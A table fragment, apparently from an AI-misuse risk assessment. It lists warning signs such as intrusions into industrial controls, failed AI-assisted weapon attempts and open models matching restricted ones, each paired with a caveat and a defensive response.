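| Intruders reach a widely used supplier or industrial controls | Up for financial and physical damage | Access may fall far short of the ability to cause disruption | Warn every customer, isolate the controls and practise manual operation |
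| A violent group fails to build a weapon with AI help | Up if the group is free to try again | An account ban may have stopped it before any technical obstacle did | Tell the authorities and find the step at which it failed |
| A model passes a test of the hardest step in an attack | Up, possibly before any incident | Tests may leave out defenders, materials and hands-on skill | Restrict access and run a realistic trial |
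| An open model matches a restricted one | Up, because account bans no longer limit access | Similar test scores can hide differences in real use | Put more effort into physical checks and repairs |
| A user plans an attack on an identified target | Up sharply for that person | Fiction, or a false identity | Prompt human review, then a report to the police |
| A year without a mass-harm attack | Down very slightly | Even at a 5% yearly rate, 95% of years would be clean | Keep existing safeguards |
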